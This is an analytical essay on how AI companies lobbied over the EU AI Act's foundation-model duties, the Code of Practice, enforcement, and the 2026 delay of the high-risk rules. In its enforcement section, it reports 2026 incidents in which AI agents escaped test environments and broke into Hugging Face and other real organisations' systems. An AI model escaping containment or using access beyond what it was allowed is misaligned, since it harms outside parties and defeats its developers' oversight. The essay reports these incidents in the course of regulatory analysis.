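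OpenAI had argued the same in September 2022, in a seven-page paper for Commission and Council officials that TIME magazine later published, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, but it accepted that others could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. A Commission source quoted by International Business Times said that officials left a meeting with the impression that OpenAI feared overregulation, and that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

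The argument works for risks that depend on the customer's purpose, as in Microsoft's restaurant example, but badly for dangerous abilities that every customer receives along with the model. Suppose 1,000 firms build chatbots on a model that can explain how to break into a hospital's network. Each firm adds a filter, and each filter has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one chatbot gives the instructions is

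$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

If 1,000 firms each rely on their own filters, an attacker needs only one filter to fail. The developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests, or keep the relevant material out of its training data, and would need to do so only once. Most customers can't retrain the model and may not know it has the harmful ability. Their filters are still useful, because if the developer's fix fails, it fails for all 1,000 firms.

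### From high-risk systems to foundation models

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and letting the Commission work out later how to do so. In March 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, went further and proposed treating systems that produce complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

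Lobbying also peaked in March, when Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea that these systems were high-risk by default. It adopted separate duties for "foundation models", Stanford University's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

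Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* calls this a success for OpenAI and adds that the company had encouraged the separate category. The outcome matches what OpenAI asked for, but OpenAI sent its 2022 paper to the Commission and the Council, while Parliament made the change, and members such as Voss had their own objections. OpenAI's meetings with members, seven of them in 2023, are more likely to have had an influence than the paper, though little is known about what it asked for in them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, recalled that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and called for "flexibility".

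Parliament's version would have imposed lighter rules than the high-risk label, but still substantial ones. Under its Article 28b, the developer of any foundation model would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to involve independent experts, govern its training data, limit energy use and register the model. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

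Stanford researchers compared existing models with these requirements in 2023 and found that their developers largely did not comply. Many scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Developers can fail such a test simply because nobody has yet required them to disclose anything, so the results are weak evidence of what compliance would cost, although companies could cite them to argue that the duties were too demanding.

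OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The most effective opposition to Article 28b came from European governments that hoped to have AI companies of their own. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said "we need more regulation" in 2022, when he was France's minister for digital affairs. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that developers of foundation models would face disproportionate costs and liability.

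Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate AI applications rather than models. The German government then adopted this position.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy sent the other governments a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct that companies would have to adopt but would write themselves. Developers would publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, and there would be no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' position, and for some weeks it was unclear whether the AI Act would pass.

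The evidence of influence is better here than for most of the demands in the earlier consultations. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron and Mistral. He later wrote that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu was describing his own success and may have exaggerated it, and he didn't say that the announcement concerned a clause of the Act. Still, the timing, the access and the matching argument all suggest influence. France also had its own reason to listen, because it wanted a national competitor to the American companies.

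The three governments lost on their main point, because the December 2023 deal contained binding duties backed by fines. But they did get much lighter duties for most models.

### Two tiers and a threshold

The Act's lower tier covers all general-purpose models placed on the EU market. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model that way, but academic and open-source groups had also asked for one.

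The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, their providers must also:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as

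$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of the model's parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations and stays below the threshold. If the developer doubles the number of parameters, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

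A developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts, and a regulator can check it, so the threshold is a much clearer test than the definition of a high-risk system. But the number doesn't measure danger directly, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, and lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

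In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold and that "only a set of transparency rules" remained for everyone else. The Future Society, a think tank, had expected about ten providers to fall into the strictest category under discussion in October 2023. Because the threshold was fixed, the upper tier was always likely to cover more companies as developers trained larger models.

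### Which requests ended up in the Act?

During the trilogue, Google, Microsoft and Meta sent national governments detailed papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Meta's 134-page paper copied the format of the negotiators' working document, with columns for the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts. The fourth column, where the negotiators would write their agreement, instead contained "Meta's suggestion". The suggestions covered dozens of articles, and Meta gave reasons for each.

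Several of the requests in these papers can be followed into the law:

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Companies' request, autumn 2023 | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Microsoft: duties only for the most capable models; Google: no special tier for advanced models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | Developers must involve them | Microsoft: remove the references | No general duty to use them |
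| Copyrighted training data | Public summary | Google and Microsoft: delete | Public summary, extended to all training content |
| Environment | Reduce use of energy and resources | Microsoft: cover "energy efficiency", not "environmental impact" | Document the model's energy use |
| Telling people they face AI | Includes chatbots | Microsoft: only image, audio and video; Google: only deepfakes | Includes chatbots |

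The developers largely got what they wanted on risk assessment and independent experts, but not on copyright and chatbots. The final law also requires them to report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not. The claim in *Byte by byte* that they "largely succeeded in preventing" much-needed requirements is therefore too strong for the final law. Corporate Europe Observatory published the report in November 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the text, so it couldn't compare that text with Meta's fourth column.

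Microsoft's success on the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because part of the match arose from the company following the negotiators. In early September it asked for "feasible requirements" for developers of foundation models. On 13 October it sent governments an updated paper proposing that the rules cover only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Microsoft had evidently heard about the talks and adjusted its request. The anonymous expert quoted in the report as saying "They detect everything" was referring to this kind of access, and Microsoft's early knowledge is good evidence of it.

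The meeting figures are further evidence of companies' access to the Commission. By autumn 2023, senior Commission officials had recorded 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78% rather than 86%.

*Byte by byte* prints no replies from the companies to its accusations, but it quotes the reasons they gave in their papers. Google compared the proposed tier for advanced models to regulating how a factory builds a car when a crash test would do. The comparison is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computing power. But it doesn't support leaving models unregulated, because a carmaker has to pass the crash test before selling the car, and Article 55 requires testing the model. On copyright, Microsoft called disclosure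 "disproportionate and burdensome" and Meta said the Act was "not the right place" to regulate it.

The European start-ups were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha credited "significant improvements on the finish line". In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Mistral and Microsoft wanted some of the same things, but Mistral also had plenty of reasons of its own to oppose Article 28b.

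### The Code of Practice as a second consultation

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should test a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice fills in these details, so developers could still argue about what the duties would involve after failing to keep them out of the Act. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

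Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts and taking comments from participants. Coulter's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon wanted to take part, as did non-profits such as Mozilla and Access Now. CCIA told Coulter that companies could continue to innovate if the experts got the Code right, but that innovating would be very difficult if the Code were "too narrow or too specific". Allied for Startups wanted manageable duties, adapted to start-ups if possible. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla worried that companies were "going out of their way to avoid transparency".

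Three parts of the Code changed noticeably between the first draft and the final version. The requests in the table come from before the drafting, since they concern the same subjects:

| Subject | Earlier request | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Microsoft, 2023: no references to independent experts | Sufficient testing by independent experts before release | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
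| List of risks | CCIA, 2024: nothing "too specific" | Six named risks, including large-scale discrimination | Four named risks, plus a duty to look for others |
| Safety reports | Mistral, 2024: no forced disclosure of business secrets | Publication, with sensitive parts removed | A published summary, only where necessary |

Under the final Code, a provider can go without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply. To claim the second exception, it has to compare the two models' test results and design. It will usually have this information only for its own models or for openly released ones, so the exception mainly helps a company that makes modest changes to a model it has already had evaluated. The exception would be hard to use for a model far more capable than any before it.

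External evaluation is the clearest case of a duty becoming stricter after the Act. Microsoft had asked for the references to independent experts to be removed. The Act's binding text does not require providers to use them, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Code then set the use of outside evaluators as the normal practice, and Microsoft signed it.

The rules on which risks developers must examine became looser in one respect and stricter in another. The four risks that every signatory must now examine are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The third draft, of March 2025, had moved discrimination to a list of further risks that developers might consider. The final version doesn't restore it to the compulsory list, but it requires signatories to search for other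 systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Lobbying may have helped to remove discrimination from the main list, but there was also a legal argument for removing it, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one, whereas helping an amateur to make a biological weapon probably requires an advanced model. The counter-argument is that a widely used model can repeat one bias across thousands of employers, which is systemic in the ordinary sense of the word.

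Developers gained most from the rules on publication. They must send the AI Office a framework explaining how they manage risk in general, and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish anything if their model is no riskier than comparable models already on the EU market. As with source code, the regulator sees much more than the public does. Independent researchers therefore can't check a company's reasons for calling a model safe unless the company chooses to publish them.

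Signatories also set their own limits for acceptable risk. They must do so in advance and in measurable terms, which makes it harder to relax a limit when a profitable model exceeds it. But the Code doesn't stop a company from choosing a lenient limit at the start.

### Did developers have privileged access to the drafting?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, said in April 2025 that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The campaigners said other participants could do little more in workshops than vote with emojis on questions and comments.

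The Commission denied this. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

The channels can hardly have been the same if one group had its own workshops. The Act itself treats the groups differently, since Article 56 says that the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". Some extra contact with developers is defensible, because the experts needed to know what tests were technically possible and developers would have to run them. But a developer can overstate how difficult a test is, and a civil society expert who isn't at the workshop can't point this out.

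The campaigners' further claim that this access weakened the Code is only partly convincing. They published before the final version, so they could judge only the drafts. The weaker publication duty and the shorter list of compulsory risks fit their account, but the rule on outside evaluators and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't. The Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay", whereas the Code gives them two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten if somebody dies.

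The US government also exerted pressure through its mission to the EU, which wrote to the Commission that April to object to the Code.

### Who signed, and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

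Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties" and said that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. The Code does go beyond the Act in some details, such as asking for outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't strictly require. But Article 55 is so general that any usable guide to it would have to add details. Meta was still bound by the Act but was free to propose another way of complying.

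The signatures don't show whether the Code is weak. A company may sign an undemanding code because it changes nothing, or a demanding one to avoid arguing with the regulator about every duty separately. But xAI accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety rules and rejected the two that apply to every developer, so safety testing was evidently not its main objection.

### Enforcement since August 2026

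The duties on new models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose penalties for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The AI Office used the first year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses providers' practices with them and asks for improvements.

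Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says that dialogue with companies remains its first choice and that it may use these powers where dialogue is not enough.

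The AI Office has few staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

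In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that during a cybersecurity test, one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

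On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to more than 30 providers, and that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The questions covered security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, copyright and transparency. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

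Reporting is already a weak point. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The public learned of the incident in September, when outside researchers described it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on the same day Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned possible recalls.

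By mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, though Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, could not independently verify this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the Office was requesting information but did not name the companies.

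The AI Office was also preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

These incidents are hard to reconcile with the argument Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made in 2022 and 2023, that risk arises only when a customer applies a model to a dangerous purpose. No customer caused the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Only the company running the test could have prevented it from the model's side, and under a law that put all the duties on deployers, nobody would have been responsible.

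It is unclear whether the adopted Act does much better. In September 2023, Microsoft asked governments to exempt foundation models "that are not placed on the market". Parliament's text, which predated Microsoft's paper, already excluded research and testing on AI systems before sale, and the final Article 2(8) extends this exclusion to models. Microsoft thus got much of what it wanted. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but legislators wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, not models that get out by accident.

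The Commission considers that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This is sensible policy, because release is too late to start securing a dangerous model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market. A recall makes little sense for a model that is not yet on the market. An order to keep test models off the internet until the developer has fixed the fault would be more useful, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators clarify whether they could require this.

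## Why were the high-risk rules postponed in 2026?

The official reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on time. These are supposed to specify how providers can meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Companies also argued that the Act duplicated other laws and made Europe less competitive.

These three arguments support different remedies. Late standards are a reason to delay the rules, and duplication is a reason to merge them. If the rules make Europe less competitive, that is a reason to have fewer of them, whenever they start. Companies often made all three arguments in one paper, so readers can easily confuse the evidence for one with the evidence for another.

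### Late standards

The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis the European Commission published with its proposal, describes two delays. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards. It did not update this request to match the final Act until June 2025, and the bodies missed their 31 August deadline. Many national governments also missed the 2 August deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

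According to Bitkom, the committee writing the standards expected the first ones in mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026, four months after the rules were due to apply. Bitkom counted about 35 standards and wrote that complying with a single one often takes more than a year. Providers can work on several standards at once, though, and not every standard will be relevant to every provider.

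Standards are voluntary, so companies could legally comply without them. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. For example, the Act requires hiring software to be appropriately accurate, and a standard could specify how to test that. Without one, the provider has to choose its own test and hope that the authority accepts it. The claim that firms could not know how to comply is therefore too strong in most cases, although they had good reason to be unsure.

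The claim that missing standards would keep products off the market was much closer to the truth for biometrics. Without standards to follow, a biometrics provider needs an outside assessment, and governments were late in setting up the authorities that approve the assessors. A provider might therefore have had a finished product and no legal way to sell it.

Bitkom asked the EU to delete Article 41, which lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. Bitkom feared that this option would discourage companies from working on the standards. But the request weakened its case, because Article 41 was the Act's remedy for the problem Bitkom was complaining about.

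The Commission's evidence on cost is thin. In September 2025, it surveyed companies in the AI Pact, which had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 replies. On the question of how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. Commission staff estimated an average increase of 34% and applied it to the yearly cost of compliance (€100–500 million) and verification (€100 million):

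$$0.34 \times (100\text{ to }500 + 100) = 68\text{ to }204 \text{ million euros a year}$$

One gets exactly 34% by using 80% for the first group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no figure. Without the zeros, the average would be 57%, so the Commission may have underestimated the cost. But the percentages only fit a total of 15 or 30 respondents, so at most 18 companies gave a figure.

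Small firms had a somewhat different problem. The Commission also consulted 106 of them, and 30% said they had difficulty knowing which rules applied to them, while 18% said they had difficulty getting access to standards and guidance. Extra time reduces that uncertainty about the rules only if the Commission uses it to explain them.

### Doing the same work twice

The Act applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, alongside the existing product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, its requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the product law. Bitkom and BDI (2026) both wanted to merge the sections and use the Section B method for all these products. Bitkom also wanted the car rules removed from the annex, arguing that vehicle approval already covered all the relevant risks.

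BDI made a similar argument about fundamental rights impact assessments. It wrote that they covered "practically the same concerns" as the assessments that privacy law requires, and asked for the requirement to be deleted. The two assessments overlap somewhat, but the Act already lets a deployer build on its privacy assessment and add only what is missing.

The evidence for overlap with other rules is broader than the evidence on cost, because the European Commission heard this complaint from every group it consulted, not only from business. But most of the complaints were general. An insurance representative, for example, said that the Act overlapped with existing insurance rules. Overlap is also a weak argument for delay, because a manufacturer that would have had to prepare two sets of documents for the same machine in 2027 will still have to prepare them in 2028.

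### Would the rules make Europe less competitive?

CCIA Europe (2025) told the Commission that digital rules had become "overlapping, fragmented, and at times contradictory" and that simplifying them would safeguard competitiveness. The Commission largely agreed. It had made competitiveness a priority for its 2024–2029 term, and it cited a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on how accumulated rules can hold companies back.

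Good evidence that the AI Act in particular had this effect is hard to find, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Commission staff admitted that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the existing framework cost businesses. They estimated that all the proposed changes to the Act together would save €297–433 million a year, about 0.05% of what the EU's information and communications sector added to the economy in 2022. Between half and three quarters of the saving came from removing companies' duty to train employees in AI, which Commission staff assumed cost each company using AI an extra €1,000 a year.

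These figures leave out products that companies launch late or not at all. BDI warned of slower releases and lower investment. Both effects are plausible but much harder to measure.

At a meeting with the Commission in July 2025, a consumer organisation cited a European Investment Bank survey in which regulation was the fourth-highest hurdle for companies. Shortages of skilled workers came first and energy costs second. The survey was not specific to AI, so regulation could be a bigger hurdle for AI developers. Still, the survey suggests that delaying one law would make little difference to the economy as a whole.

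The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, so it does not by itself put European firms at a disadvantage in their home market. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argues that looser rules could even strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate digital markets. The counter-argument is that compliance has fixed costs, which a large American company can spread over many more customers than a European start-up can.

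Not all start-ups wanted looser rules. In its submission *Digital Package and Omnibus* (2025), the French start-up association France Digitale asks for clarity and predictability and warns against using simplification to weaken the EU's laws on large platforms.

### From industry letters to a new law

Industry's demands grew during 2025. In January, several associations published Orgalim's *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025). They mainly complained that the Commission might add requirements through guidelines and codes, and that the process of applying the Act was complex. In June, DIGITALEUROPE sent recommendations for changing the Act itself. In July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause.

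The standards bodies missed their August deadline, and in September the Commission opened its call for evidence on simplifying digital law. Its staff counted 512 replies, though the Commission's proposal gave the number as 513. Business associations sent 35.9% of the replies and companies 27.2%, together 63%. NGOs sent 9.4%, trade unions 2.2% and consumer organisations 1.6%.

Most businesses that discussed the high-risk rules wanted a later start, but they disagreed about how to arrange it. Some asked for a year without fines while companies complied voluntarily. Others wanted to postpone the rules until the standards were ready, with suggested delays of 6 to 24 months. A third group preferred different dates for different sectors. Many small firms asked for guidance and subsidised assessments rather than changes to the law.

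Almost all NGOs that replied, and some standards bodies, opposed a delay. They argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. This concern is reasonable, because a firm that had prepared for August 2026 would have spent its money early, while a competitor that had gambled on a delay would have saved it.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that standards, common specifications or guidelines gave companies enough support (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The rules would then apply after a transition period, which BDI gave as six months for the uses listed in Annex III. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would apply on fixed final dates.

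BDI disliked this arrangement because the Commission could start the countdown at any time, and companies could not predict when. Companies would also have gained time by working slowly on the standards, which they help to write. Parliament and the Council solved both problems by keeping only the final dates.

BDI also doubted that the legislators would finish before August, and asked them to pass the delay separately. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiating with the Council the same day. Mondaq reports that the two had expected to agree in late April but could not settle how the Act should apply to products in Annex I. They had a draft agreement by 8 May. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June.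 The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, since the Commission proposed in November much of what it had refused in July. But the deadline missed between those months gave the Commission a reason for the delay that did not depend on companies' claims, and public authorities were also concerned about the timing.

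### What industry asked for and what it got

The table compares what Bitkom requested in 2025 and what BDI requested in February 2026 with the Commission's proposal and the adopted law. "Small mid-caps" are companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

| Subject | Bitkom and BDI | Commission, November 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, due August 2026 | 24 months later (August 2028) | When support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
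| Products in Annex I, due August 2027 | 24 months later (August 2029) | When support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Smaller firms | BDI: include small mid-caps in existing relief | Simpler documents and lower fines for small mid-caps | Relief for small mid-caps |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | Bitkom: abolish the register; BDI: end this duty | End this duty | Duty stays |
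| AI literacy of staff | Not a main demand | Governments and the Commission encourage training; companies have no duty | Companies keep a duty, in softer wording |
| Machinery and other products | Apply AI rules only through product laws | Keep both sets of rules, with simpler approval of inspection bodies | Machinery law covers machinery; a mechanism reduces overlap for other products |
| Marking AI-generated content | BDI: 12 more months, for new systems too | Until 2 February 2027 for systems already on sale | Until 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
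| New bans | None requested | None | Sexual deepfakes of real people without consent; child sexual abuse material |

Industry's clearest gain beyond the Commission's proposal was on machinery. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the machinery regulation, which is close to what Bitkom and BDI wanted for all products. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, the Commission can limit the AI Act where the product law already has similar AI requirements, so manufacturers must wait for its decision.

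The delay followed the Commission's final dates exactly, so Bitkom and BDI got none of the extra months they had asked for. December 2027 is still 16 months later than the original date. Legislators rejected the Commission's plan to end registration for exempt systems, so authorities can still see which providers claim the exemption in Article 6(3). They loosened the limits on using sensitive data to check for bias, but less than the Commission had proposed.

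Legislators shortened the extra time that the Commission had offered providers for marking AI-generated content. Providers had asked for more time because they would have to add machine-readable marks to systems already on sale. The other transparency duties were not delayed. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), they have applied since 2 August 2026, including to older systems.

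The new bans made the Act stricter and went furthest beyond the amendment's original purpose, which the Commission had presented as simplification. They cover "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council added them and set 2 December 2026 as their starting date.

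Some changes pleased governments as much as companies. Many national governments had told the Commission that they lacked the money and experts to supervise AI. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider, except in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance. Governments also have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies can test AI systems. That was a loss for business, because both large and small firms had asked for more sandboxes.

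### A delay without an impact assessment

The Jacques Delors Centre objected that the Commission had counted only savings. It gave the example of the register, where Commission staff estimated that 1,485 companies would each spend two and a half hours registering exempt systems at €40 an hour, or €148,500 a year across the EU. The staff did not estimate what it would cost authorities to find these systems without a register. The think tank added that companies already preparing for August 2026 might now face additional costs.

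The Commission replied that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. That is hard to accept in the case of the delay, because businesses responding to the call for evidence had proposed three ways to arrange it, with lengths from 6 to 24 months. The Commission could have compared these with one another, and with keeping the original date and writing common specifications.

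Commission staff considered the effect on people's rights and conceded that a later start could delay the benefits of the Act. They judged this proportionate because companies would otherwise face rules they could not follow, or could follow only at extreme cost. That argument is reasonable for biometric systems without an inspection body, but weaker for hiring software, whose providers can assess their own systems. Data protection authorities warned that the later dates could harm fundamental rights.

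The criticism that the consultation was narrow is only partly fair. Anyone could answer the call for evidence, and the Commission held three earlier public consultations that touched on simplification. But the call closed five weeks before the proposal appeared, and respondents had no draft text to comment on. The Commission also relied on "reality checks", meetings with selected companies and civil society groups.

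The procedure for an earlier simplification law, on companies' environmental and social duties, was much worse. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) found in *By invitation only* that a closed meeting replaced a public consultation, and that business interests made up at least two thirds of the 110 organisations on the participant list. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the preparation of that law. The Ombudsman's finding does not cover the AI amendment, although critics of both laws object to the lack of an impact assessment.

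### More time, much the same rules

Some lawyers thought the amendment changed too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that postponing them does not change this.

Companies were also dissatisfied with the wider simplification programme that includes the AI amendment. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. The interviewees found the programme too slow, too costly and too complicated. A representative of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks.

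If late standards were the real problem, postponing the rules was the right remedy, provided the delay is long enough. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring software will have about a year to apply the standards if the full set is ready in December 2026, as the committee's estimates suggested. A year is roughly what Bitkom said a company needs to apply one standard. Further delays to the standards would revive the argument for postponement, and companies now know that it can succeed.

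The delay may also permanently exempt some products. Under the Act's legacy clause, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. As BDI noted, the Commission's proposal made clear that this protection extends to later copies of the same model. A firm that starts selling hiring software in 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged could therefore keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the first sale.

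## Did the same arguments return in frontier AI rules outside the EU?

Most of the same arguments returned when American states began writing rules for the most capable models, known there as frontier models. Developers again warned about competitiveness and asked to keep safety information secret. They also asked for one national law instead of separate state laws, a demand that hardly arose in the EU, where the AI Act was itself the common rule.

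### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down.

In August, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Its main argument was that regulation should be federal, because chemical and biological weapons are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. OpenAI wrote that if states competed for the few available experts, oversight would get worse everywhere. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and said the country needed a federal framework to stay ahead of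 China.

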